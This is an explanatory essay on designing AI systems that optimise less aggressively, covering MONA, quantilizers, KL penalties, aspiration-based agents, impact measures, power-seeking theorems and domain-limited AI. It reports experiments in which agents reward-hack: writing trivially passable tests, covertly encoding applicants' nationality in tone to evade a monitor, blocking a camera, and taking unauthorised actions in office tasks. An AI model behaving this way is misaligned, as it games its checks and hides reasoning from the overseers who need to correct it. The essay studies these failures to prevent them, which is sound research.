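where *r*ᵢ is the reward at that step and γ, at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. An action that disables a camera can therefore earn credit for a theft several steps later. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval", replaces this sum with

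*r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward for the action, and the approval term *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the job. The overseer may be a person, another AI model or a written rule. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer. Disabling the camera earns no credit for the later theft. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under this rule, the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence its current approval, for example by misleading the overseer about what an action will do.

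The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments, using the same feedback for both. In the first, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote a set of tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that it had never seen. The MONA agent got less measured reward but wrote better code. The researchers had to tell the model at the start that it was a bad programmer, because it was already so good at such problems that it had little room to improve. They think this affected its learning in subtle ways.

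In another environment, the agent handled loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers had constructed the data so that the applicant's cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time and nationality always did. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The agent with ordinary training almost never set off the monitor, yet it scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to hide the nationality in its tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English applicant with more doubt. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The MONA agent's performance did not change, and it scored about as well as possible without the hidden information.

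In one run of this experiment, however, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's signal, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The agent with ordinary training still hid the information. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that Gemini already tended to avoid mentioning nationality, and that this shaped what it learned. An agent can therefore learn to conceal its reasoning without a penalty from the monitor.

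The last environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which the agent should push one box into a hole. It earns 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. An honest solution of 10 steps would earn 0.9, and a hack of 20 steps would earn 1.8. Agents that optimised over many steps learned the hack, while the MONA agent did not. In the team's released data for neural network agents, the hacking rate was 91.5% with ordinary training and 0% with MONA, and the MONA agent behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

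### The price of a short view

These results depend on where the approval comes from. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish each application, and used the result as the approval for the agent's summary. The agent again learned to covertly signal nationality through the summary's tone, because the frozen copy used the signal to make a more profitable decision. A prediction market could fail in the same way, since traders might notice the signal and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer should therefore base approval on whether a step seems sensible in advance, without checking how it turns out.

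In Camera Dropbox, the approval came from a policy already known to behave well, which a developer wouldn't normally have. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced that policy with simple classifiers trained on examples of intended behaviour and hacking. In the best run the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath points out that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most configurations were run only once. It is unclear whether longer training would produce a useful agent or bring the hacking back.

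Even with good approval, MONA reduces performance somewhat. AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move, because an overseer would have had no reason to approve it. If the approval for each action accurately reflects how well an expert could continue from there, the agent will still do at least as well as the expert, and it may do better by choosing better actions along the way. But it can't learn a strategy whose value the overseer can't see. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to study MONA for much more capable systems but not to use it on the systems of the time, for which they thought better monitoring was enough.

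MONA also can't prevent a hack that takes only one step. In the programming environment, the agent could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer without solving the problem. Longer hacks are still possible too. An agent may stumble on the first part of one because it pays off immediately, or it may have acquired a goal during earlier training. Developers can reduce the risk by making each step small enough for the overseer to judge. For a strongly superhuman system, each step would have to be too small to cause a disaster by itself, and Farquhar and colleagues don't know how small that is.

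## Can a system be made to try less hard and disturb less?

A satisficer can stop once a plan is good enough, but its rule doesn't favour a few buckets of water over a flood. Designers have looked for ways to add that preference, such as keeping the system close to what trusted people would do, giving it a target range instead of a score to raise, or penalising the changes it makes to the rest of the world.

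### Choosing from the better part of what people do

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a human could take in the situation, weighted by how likely a human would be to take each one. The agent ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one at random according to their weights. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. With *q* = 1 the agent imitates people, and as *q* approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser that considers only actions a person might take.

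MIRI's example of a risky goal is making money on the stock market, because a maximiser would have no regard for whether it caused a crash. Suppose human traders choose between four plans with the frequencies in the third column:

| Plan | Expected profit | Human traders | Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | Quantilizer, *q* = 0.01 | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy an index fund | 5% | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
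| Pick well-known shares | 7% | 25% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Research neglected companies | 12% | 4.9% | 49% | 90% | 0% |
| Manipulate prices and risk a crash | 60% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 100% |

With *q* = 0.1, the quantilizer's expected profit is about 10%, compared with 6% for the average trader. It manipulates prices ten times as often as people do, or a hundred times as often with *q* = 0.01.

These ratios follow from a general limit. Let D(*a*) be the probability of action *a* under the trusted distribution, and Q(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer. The actions that the quantilizer keeps add up to a fraction *q* of the trusted distribution, so it has to divide their probabilities by *q* to make them add up to 1. An action at the cut-off may keep only part of its weight, and everything below the cut-off gets 0. Therefore, for every action,

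Q(*a*) ≤ D(*a*)/*q*

Now let *c*(*a*) be the expected harm from action *a*, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ D(*a*) *c*(*a*)

The expected harm is at most 1/*q* times what it would be if the system just imitated the trusted people. Nobody needs to know what the harms are or mention them in the goal, and the limit holds however badly the designer wrote the utility function. Taylor also showed that quantilizing is the best of all strategies that keep expected harm within this limit.

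The guarantee is much weaker for a system that acts many times. Suppose each trusted action has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster. With *q* = 0.01, the chance for the quantilizer is at most one in 10,000 per action. Over 10,000 independent actions, the chance of at least one disaster could then be as high as

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%,

while the trusted people would run a risk of about 1%. The 63% is a worst case, in which every disastrous action ranks in the top 1%. But that is plausible if disasters come from drastic plans that score well.

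A quantilizer gives weaker protection against harms that take several steps if it chooses each step separately. If a fraud needs three unusual steps, and a person takes each one time in 1,000, a person would commit the whole fraud once in a billion attempts. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 that chooses each step separately could take each with a probability of one in ten, and so complete the fraud once in 1,000 attempts. If it ranked complete plans and chose only once, the probability of fraud would be at most one in ten million. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to decisions with many steps and gives an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

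The same limit applies to brilliant plans. If people would think of a particular cure for tuberculosis once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 chooses it at most once in ten million. A smaller *q* makes the cure more likely, but it loosens the limit on disasters by the same factor. The formula depends only on how unusual a plan is, so it treats a plan that nobody has thought of the same way as one that everybody has rejected.

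Quantilizers avoid one weakness of satisficers, which may build a maximiser to do the job for them. A quantilizer would rarely do this if the trusted people rarely do. That was a safe assumption about human workers in 2015, but programmers now hand work to AI agents every day, so a distribution based on their actions would include a lot of delegation.

### When the guarantee applies

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, asked which mistakes in a goal a quantilizer can tolerate. He splits what the designer really wants into the stated reward *U* and a hidden part *I* that the designer left out. If *I* can only subtract from the reward, and the human demonstrations lose at most *k* through it on average, the quantilizer's true performance is at least

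E[*U*] − *k*/*q*

where E[*U*] is the stated reward it expects to earn.

The guarantee disappears if people also do valuable things that the stated reward omits. For example, some traders might report fraud, which earns them nothing, while others commit it. The good and the harm could cancel out in the human average, but a quantilizer that ranks plans by profit might keep the fraud and drop the reporting. Carey proves that if the part of the value that the reward omits has no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee. If that part can be very good but only moderately bad, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full optimisation, never from anything in between.

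He also tested quantilizers in three simple games. In one, a simulated hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward, although its designer wanted it to travel. An ordinary reinforcement learner leaned so far that it fell over. Quantilizers trained on human play beat the ordinary learner in all three games. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game, the only one where the guarantee applied. The 2019 evidence therefore favours quantilizing over maximising a bad reward, but is much weaker on whether quantilizing improves on copying people.

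A commenter on the newsletter of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls training a quantilizer an open problem. Developers can get something similar without training by having a language model write *N* responses and returning the one that a reward model scores highest. This method, best-of-*N*, can return a response only if it is among the *N* samples, so the probability of returning any given response is at most *N* times the probability that the model would write it in a single try. A quantilizer with *q* = 1/*N* has the same limit.

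Best-of-*N* also shows how hard it is to choose *q*. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes cases in which stronger selection first improves the answers' true quality and then, past a "hacking threshold", makes it worse. In other cases quality rises throughout, falls from the start, or falls before it rises. To find the threshold, a developer must measure true quality, and perhaps nobody can do that for superhuman work.

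### When a model stands in for the trusted people

Nobody has a complete list of what trusted people would do, so a designer would have to train a model to predict it. Developers of language models already do something like this. They train a base model to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning to raise its reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the base model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

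KL(π‖β) = Σ π(*a*) × ln(π(*a*)/β(*a*))

where π(*a*) is the probability that the trained agent takes action *a* and β(*a*) is the probability under the base model. The unit is the nat. If the agent always does something that the base model would do one time in 1,000, the distance is ln(1,000), or about 6.9 nats. A quantilizer's distance from its trusted distribution is never more than ln(1/*q*), which is 4.6 nats for *q* = 0.01.

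Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that keeping an agent close to a model trained to imitate people gives much less protection than keeping it close to the people themselves. Training teaches the model to give a reasonable probability to whatever people do, but not to rule out everything they would never do. Suppose people never sabotage their employer's computers, but the model was trained on too little data to rule it out and gives sabotage a probability of one in 1,000. An agent allowed to diverge from the model by 7 nats could commit sabotage every time and stay within its limit, although its divergence from the people, by the same measure, would be infinite.

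New situations make this worse. A careful predictor has to consider many theories about how people would act in circumstances it has never seen, and should give more weight to simple ones, such as "do whatever gets the most reward". Cohen and colleagues prove that after any unprecedented event, some policy can get nearly the maximum reward with a total KL divergence that depends mainly on how long it takes to describe the goal and the event. The divergence occurs when the agent changes its behaviour, with almost none added afterwards, however long it runs. More training data helps very little, because there is nearly always some simple event that has not happened yet. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

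The proof concerns an ideal predictor that considers every theory a computer could express, which no real machine can do. To test whether the argument holds in practice, the researchers trained an agent to play a teacher in written conversations, using the language model Mixtral as both the base model and the student. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5 out of 1.

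With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student fell silent too. The agent used most of its budget at the start to establish this pattern. With 10 nats, it did so only part of the time. A budget of 10 nats is enough to guarantee behaviour that the base model would show once in about 22,000 conversations, and the researchers doubt that real teachers stay silent even that often. GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the base model to the 20-nat agent in 89% of comparisons. Longer conversations didn't reduce the problem, and with 20 nats they increased the share of empty replies.

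A silent teacher is a mild failure, and the experiment tests only part of the argument. The agent did exploit a simple behaviour that the base model had not ruled out. But the theory concerns behaviour that is simple because it maximises reward, and silence is simple regardless of reward. The models were also weak by today's standards, so the result doesn't show how a much more capable agent would use its budget.

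As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic model of the trusted people. It keeps every theory that is still reasonably probable and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three theories put the chance of sabotage at 2%, 0.5% and 0, the model uses 0. Its probabilities therefore usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a human for help. That probability falls towards zero over time. As long as the model has kept the true theory, it never makes an action more probable than the people would, so a KL limit works at least as well as if the designer had used the people themselves.

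No one knows how to build this model efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues have not tested it experimentally. They say a collection of separately trained models might approximate it, but are reluctant to rely on that where a mistake could be catastrophic. They also accept that the method would limit a superhuman system's performance, and aim for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

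### Pessimism about the reward

Other researchers have applied pessimism to the reward instead. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a reward model adjusted so that it doesn't overrate unfamiliar answers. An agent trained on it did better without a KL penalty than with one. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes a similar correction for best-of-*N*, which subtracts points from responses unlike the model's typical output. These corrections could make the flaw in the model of the trusted people harder to exploit, though they don't repair it. When that model fails to rule out an action, the agent has less reason to take that action if its reward looks poor.

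*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) argues that whether a KL penalty works may depend on how rare very large errors in the reward are. If they are extremely rare, a loose penalty can still lead to good results. But if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge ones are not so rare, an agent can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model.

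An agent that spends 0.1% of its time on answers that the reward model overrates by at least a million points adds at least 1,000 points to its average reward. If the base model writes such answers once in 10¹² attempts, this raises the agent's KL divergence from the base model by only about 0.02 nats. If their probability is e^(−1,000,000), the increase is about 1,000 nats. A quantilizer would prevent even the smaller shift, because it limits how much more likely each action can become. With *q* = 0.01, it would give those answers at most once in 10¹⁰ attempts. Kwa and colleagues found that the errors of the reward models they examined looked light-tailed, but they warn that future sources of reward may be different.

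### Aiming for a range

A quantilizer still ranks actions by a score. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* describes a project that tries to do without utility functions altogether, and Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, work out the mathematics. One of them is Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. Their agent receives a description of acceptable results, which they call an aspiration set. For example, a user might want ten pieces of fruit, any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. If *o* is the number of oranges, *a* the number of apples and *c* the cost in euros, the set contains every combination with

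*o* + *a* = 10 and *c* ≤ 10, where *o* and *a* are not negative.

Eleven pieces are as unacceptable as nine, and a cost of €6 is no better than €9.

The agent plans with a model of its environment that covers every situation, every action and the probability of each result. It calculates which average totals it can still reach from each situation. At each step it picks one candidate action by any criterion the designer likes, then adds corrective candidates that would move the expected total in other directions. It gives each candidate its own target, as close to the original as that action allows. It then chooses among the candidates at random, with probabilities that keep the overall average acceptable and make the first candidate as likely as possible. After acting, it carries the new target into the next situation and repeats the procedure.

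Suppose the aspiration is an average of exactly ten apples, and the agent's free choice is a small stall where it can expect to get between four and eight. At a wholesaler, it could expect between 12 and 20. The agent sets targets of eight for the stall and 12 for the wholesaler, and goes to each with a probability of 50%. The average is ten, as required, but the agent doesn't expect to get ten apples from either place. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that reduce this kind of variation, but they guarantee only the average.

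The procedure provably meets any achievable aspiration if the environment is finite, never returns to an earlier situation and matches the agent's model. The computing time for each step is manageable. Tests in small random environments suggest that the preparation is fast too, but this has not been proven. Early experiments suggest that an agent tracking only one quantity could learn to meet aspirations without a complete model.

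An aspiration set doesn't constrain quantities the designer left out, so an agent could buy the fruit for €9 and also burn down the stall. Dima and colleagues address this through the criteria for the free choice. Their suggestions include avoiding situations in which the agent could make the future very unpredictable if it malfunctioned or tried to, and staying close to a default policy learned from people. They advise against taking any of these measures to its extreme, and prefer choosing actions at random, with safer ones more likely. The criteria are heuristics and haven't been proven to prevent serious harm.

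### Putting a price on side effects

An impact measure is meant to cover the omitted quantities without listing them. When the agent changes the world beyond its task, the measure subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward. In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed using a very large number of measurements to compare the world in which an AI operates with the world in which nobody switched it on. The individual measurements don't have to be important, because an AI that changed the world drastically would probably disturb many of them.

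Later measures are based on what the agent could still do. As *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) recounts, relative reachability penalises actions that leave the agent less able to reach desirable states, which encourages it to keep its actions reversible. For example, a robot that can stand in any of ten places in a room with a vase has 20 possible states, because the vase can be whole or broken. If the robot moves a chair and puts it back, it can still reach all 20, but if it breaks the vase, it permanently loses the ten in which the vase is whole. However, a measure that counts only losses would not penalise the robot for seizing a factory, which would let it reach more states than before.

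Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises gains as well. The designer chooses *n* auxiliary goals, which need not resemble anything people want. In its basic form, the agent's reward for taking action *a* in state *s* is

R(*s*, *a*) − (λ/*n*) × Σ |Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − Qᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

Here R is the reward for the task, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) is how much of auxiliary goal *i* the agent could achieve if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that goal. λ sets the size of the penalty. An action that greatly changes the agent's ability to achieve many different goals probably also affects the goals people care about.

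Suppose a laboratory system with three auxiliary goals could achieve 10 points on each if it did nothing:

| Action | Task reward | Attainable on the three goals | Average change | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Order reagents | 5 | 9, 10, 11 | 0.67 | 4.33 | 4.93 |
| Seize the laboratory's computers | 8 | 30, 25, 20 | 15 | −7 | 6.5 |

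With a penalty weight of λ = 0.1 the system seizes the computers, with λ = 1 it orders reagents, and with λ above 7.5 it does nothing. Computers are useful for almost any goal, so attainable utility preservation (AUP) directly penalises the kind of resource gathering that instrumental convergence predicts.

The designers of AUP tested it in 2020, first in small grid worlds and then in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells grow and die according to simple rules. In SafeLife, one randomly generated auxiliary goal was enough to prevent many side effects, with a modest loss in task performance. In a game world like this, an experimenter can count every broken pattern. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* extends the approach to allow other scoring functions in place of the Q-values, and adjusts λ while the system is running, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

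### Compared with what?

Every impact measure needs a baseline, a version of the world to compare with. Suppose a system treats a hospital patient for tuberculosis. If the baseline is the world as it was when the system started, all later changes count against the system, including those made by other people. It would then have a reason to stop the hospital from building a new wing.

The designer could instead set the baseline to the world as it would have been if the system had never acted. This removes the system's reason to interfere with the builders, but it creates a problem called offsetting. The patient is dead in the baseline world, so everything the patient does after being cured counts as a departure from it. Once the system has earned its reward for the cure, it could lower its penalty by killing the patient.

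AUP compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the patient is cured, killing them would count as a change. But this baseline also removes the reason for useful repairs. If the system has left a gas tap open, doing nothing lets the room fill with gas and incurs no penalty, while closing the tap may incur one. The penalty would have to come when the system opened the tap, which requires the system to foresee the consequences.

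A good baseline doesn't settle which effects people want. A strong penalty on change would discourage harm, but it would also discourage a cure for tuberculosis, which would change millions of lives. An agent might also build a helper that gains power on its behalf, while the agent's own ability to pursue the auxiliary goals stays about the same. The designer would have to extend the measure to everything the agent creates, which is as hard as counting the effort of the enchanted broomstick's helpers.

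### Side effects of language-model agents

AI agents that use email and calendars already cause more ordinary side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading language models on 201 office tasks and checked the record of each run for unauthorised actions, such as changing the wrong item or contacting the wrong person. The agents took at least one such action in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. A developer who measured only success would have missed those last cases.

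Most of the risk came from ambiguous requests, where the rate was 38.8%, compared with an average of 8.4% for the other kinds of trap. The agents seem to have guessed what the user meant when they should have asked. They were not gathering resources or weighing plans against a baseline. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) also reports guessing in its own experiments, where none of the trained agents learned to ask which of several contacts the user had in mind. It cites work that traces the habit to training on text prediction, which teaches a model to fill in missing details. Cohen and colleagues' pessimistic model, which is only theoretical, would ask for help in such cases.

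In practice, developers limit side effects with rules outside the model. *Small agents should know what their tools do* describes one guard that blocks hard-to-reverse actions and another that gives each action only the permissions it needs. The first resembles relative reachability, but it uses a list of dangerous actions instead of a calculation over all future states. Such guards suit an agent that manages a calendar, where people know which actions they can undo. But a superhuman system could cause irreversible harm through a series of steps that each look reversible.

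### Agents that don't maximise may still seek power

Alexander Turner, one of the designers of AUP, has also examined whether an agent becomes safer just by giving up maximisation. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) find that agents that choose in many other ways also tend to seek power. They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, simplified to three outcomes. Pac-Man can let a ghost kill him, or he can escape and get either a cherry or an apple.

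The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six orders. In each, a maximiser picks the outcome worth 10, a minimiser picks the one worth 0, and a satisficer with a threshold of 3 picks at random between the outcomes worth 10 and 5. The last column of the table adds a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5. Its trusted players let the ghost catch them 98% of the time and take each fruit 1% of the time.

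| Utility of death | Orders | Maximiser survives | Minimiser survives | Satisficer survives | Quantilizer survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 2 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 2% |
| 0 | 2 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 4% |
| Average | 6 | 67% | 67% | 67% | 2% |

Although none of them has a specific preference for survival, the maximiser, the minimiser and the satisficer each survive in two-thirds of cases on average, because two of the three outcomes require Pac-Man to be alive.

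Turner and Tadepalli call a way of choosing retargetable if changing its goal can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Let A be a set of outcomes and B a larger set that contains *n* copies of A, as the two fruits are two copies of death. They prove that for any retargetable agent of this kind, if one takes a goal and reassigns its utilities in every possible way, then

(number of versions that favour B) ≥ *n* × (number of versions that favour A)

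If staying switched on leaves 500 times as many outcomes open as being switched off, at least 500 times as many versions of a goal favour staying on as favour being switched off. This result covers every agent whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of its options, including satisficers that choose at random among acceptable outcomes. It also covers quantilizers whose trusted distribution gives every outcome the same probability.

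A quantilizer based on human behaviour is different (see the last column of the table) because its choices also depend on the trusted distribution, which stays the same when the goal changes. Whatever the goal, the quantilizer's probability of surviving is at most 2% ÷ 0.5, or 4%. The theorem is therefore a strong objection to choosing at random among all the plans that would work, but not to quantilizers with a well-chosen distribution.

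The theorem counts possible goals, but developers don't choose goals at random. A carefully written goal may be one of the few that favour shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli also say that their results don't prove that anyone will build a power-seeking AI, and that the results are no cause for concern if the system shares human interests or can't be retargeted. But people want general systems because they can direct them to many tasks. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an early learning algorithm called DQN never found its way out of the first room, so changing the reward couldn't make it leave. Better algorithms can explore the whole level, and most rewards give them a reason to leave the first room. A bounded system that takes many kinds of orders would be retargetable in the same way, so whatever restrains it has to stay in place when the orders change. A trusted distribution can provide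 that restraint only if the people it describes rarely seek power.

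## Can superhuman ability be kept to one domain?

A system that only predicts the shapes of proteins can't commit fraud, whatever it is told to do, so it needs much less restraint than a system that follows many kinds of instructions. Limiting a system to one field therefore looks like the most practical of the five limits, and engineers have built narrow systems for decades. But "medical AI" can mean either a system with no abilities outside medicine or a general system used in a hospital. The general system keeps its other abilities, and its designers have to worry about them.

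### General ability from many services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that people could get everything they want from general intelligence without building a general agent. He proposes "comprehensive AI services". Each service delivers a bounded result using bounded resources in a bounded time, as a program does when it translates a document. The services are comprehensive when they cover every task people want done, including developing new services.

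Suppose a hospital needs a tool that designs tuberculosis drugs, and none exists. One service interprets the request and asks about anything unclear. Others suggest designs for the tool, train it and test it, and people decide whether to use it. The finished tool proposes molecules but can't develop AI, so it can't improve itself. If it needs an upgrade, the development services supply one based on reports from every hospital that uses it. Together, the services can respond to any request, so the whole system is generally intelligent even though no single service has to be.

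Drexler explains self-improvement the same way. AI research consists of tasks that people do, so if AI can eventually speed up every human task, it will speed up AI research too. The improvement happens in a research process that people can inspect, not inside one agent that rewrites itself. He thinks this leaves little reason to build such an agent, since anyone who could build one would find it easier to build the services.

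A service with a narrow task can still have broad knowledge. Drexler expects a translation service to benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, because people write about those subjects, but its task would end with the last sentence of the document. Developers who reward both quality and efficiency would also discourage computation that didn't improve the translation. Drexler argues from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis that even a very high level of intelligence can serve a small goal, and a goal that ends with a document gives little reason to gather resources or avoid shutdown.

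This is a good answer to the idea that intelligence brings ambition. But training could still produce a translator with a component that has an open-ended goal. AI development has also moved away from Drexler's picture. In 2019, companies usually trained a separate network for each service. Now a single language model can translate, write code and answer medical questions, and a developer can create a new service by giving it new instructions. Customers see a catalogue of bounded services, much as Drexler predicted, but one general system may provide them all. Even separate services might come to act together as a single agent.

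### The zone between useful and dangerous

In *Bounded AI might be viable* (2025), Mateusz Bagiński proposes limiting what a system can do. He imagines a space with one dimension for each ability. Some combinations of abilities would deliver a large part of the benefits of superintelligence without enabling an AI to cause a catastrophe that nobody could interrupt. He calls this region the "Goldilocks Zone of Capabilities", and a Bounded AI is a system that stays inside it.

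Suppose, for example, that only chemistry and persuasion matter, each scored from 0 to 10. Finding new drugs requires a chemistry score of at least 8, and a system becomes dangerous when its two scores add up to more than 12. A system that scores 9 for chemistry and 2 for persuasion is useful and safe, but it would be dangerous if its persuasion score rose to 5. Systems in the zone, which are both useful and safe, therefore have uneven abilities. The existence of such a zone is a conjecture, and Bagiński lists it among his open questions, along with the zone's size and shape.

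Since nobody can measure exactly where a system lies, people also need to be able to stop it. Bagiński asks how large its effects could be and whether people could interrupt them, both inside its domain and outside. One of his examples is a laboratory assistant that searches the scientific literature for drug candidates and tests them in glassware or on organoids, small pieces of tissue that imitate an organ. His risks and safety measures for it can be arranged roughly like this:

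| | How large could the effects be? | Could people interrupt them? |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the laboratory | Damaged equipment, or a drug with disastrous effects that appear late | A trusted person or a non-AI program checks each experiment before it runs |
| Outside the laboratory | Small, if the assistant can't manipulate people or copy itself | Animal and human trials come before any wider use of a drug |

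The assistant must be able to understand papers, use search tools, use what it reads to search through possible molecules, and design and troubleshoot experiments. Bagiński says it must not have a good understanding of human psychology and social dynamics, or the computer engineering skills to copy itself or escape. He wants stricter limits on effects outside the domain, because people have less control there. The builders must also understand the domain well enough to notice problems early. He thinks this rules out handing over all of AI safety research, but not some parts of it.

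The forbidden abilities look hard to separate from the required ones. People write scientific papers to persuade other people, and a paper on a tuberculosis trial may discuss why patients stopped taking their tablets. An assistant that browses the web and repairs automated experiments also needs some skill with computers. As evidence that abilities can separate, Bagiński notes that OpenAI's o1 model could answer PhD-level questions but couldn't play noughts and crosses perfectly. That observation dates from early 2025, and nobody designed the gap. He acknowledges that it isn't clear how long such gaps will last.

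The evidence from human abilities is mixed. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which suggests a common core. But dyslexia can impair reading, and dyscalculia can impair arithmetic, without affecting general intelligence. Bagiński wonders whether an AI could be designed to have a similar profile.

Bagiński also distinguishes a model from the system that contains it. A model gains abilities when programmers give it tools, and it may lose some when a monitor checks its work. He discusses a proposal to train a scientific AI entirely on texts translated into Sumerian. A weaker model would translate the AI's output into English, but only if the output concerned medical research. If the AI escaped, it would struggle to manipulate anyone, and new Sumerian text on the internet would look suspicious. Bagiński doesn't treat this as a finished plan, and a superhuman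 system might learn English quickly. He says that such measures in general work only if the model can't get around them.

### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

Microsoft's public plans include limits on domain. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI had barred the company from pursuing its own AGI research and capped the size of the models it could train. In November 2025, after these restrictions ended, Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, announced a new superintelligence team.

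In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) says the team aims to build systems that are "problem-oriented and tend towards the domain specific", with real restrictions on their autonomy. He says nobody he has met can explain how to guarantee the safety of a system designed to keep getting smarter than people. He argues that a series of superintelligences for particular domains would be easier to align and contain. He admits that less safe kinds of superintelligence might develop faster, and says that overcoming this problem would take coordination between companies and governments.

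Two of his three main applications, medicine and clean energy, are recognisable fields. The third is an AI companion for everyone, which would help people learn, get things done and feel supported. It would need some competence in almost anything its user does, and a good understanding of people, which is one of the abilities Bagiński forbids his laboratory assistant.

Suleyman's leading example is MAI-DxO, a system for medical diagnosis. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They kept the most recent 56 hidden during development, partly because the models might have seen older cases in training. Each case starts with a few sentences about the patient, after which the diagnostician can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model has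 the full case file and reveals a finding only in response to a specific request. If the diagnostician orders a test that the original doctors never ran, this model generates a result consistent with the rest of the case, because replying "not available" would have been a clue.

Another model grades the diagnosis on a five-point scale, and a score of 4 or more counts as correct. Here are the results, with costs that include tests and visits to a doctor:

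| Diagnostician | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, cheaper setting | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Suleyman writes that human doctors "max out at about 20%", but 20% is the physicians' average in the paper. They were generalists with a median of 12 years' experience, and they worked without the colleagues, textbooks and search engines that doctors would normally consult on a difficult case. The comparison therefore doesn't show that MAI-DxO would beat a hospital team. The automatic grading is a smaller concern, because Microsoft's own physicians mostly agreed with it when they regraded a sample of the diagnoses. In four of the five disagreements, they thought it had been too strict.

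### One general model in five roles

MAI-DxO uses a general-purpose language model, not a specialised medical one, to play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases and another chooses tests. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the last checks the panel's work for errors. After a structured debate, the panel asks a question, orders tests or gives its diagnosis. The best results came with OpenAI's o3, but Nori and colleagues also tried the method on models from the Gemini, Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and Llama families. It raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across models from different providers.

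Most of the diagnostic skill was already in o3. With only brief instructions to ask questions, order tests and give a diagnosis, o3 scored 78.6%, which accounts for about nine-tenths of MAI-DxO's lead over the physicians. The panel's clearest contribution was matching o3's accuracy for less than a third of the cost.

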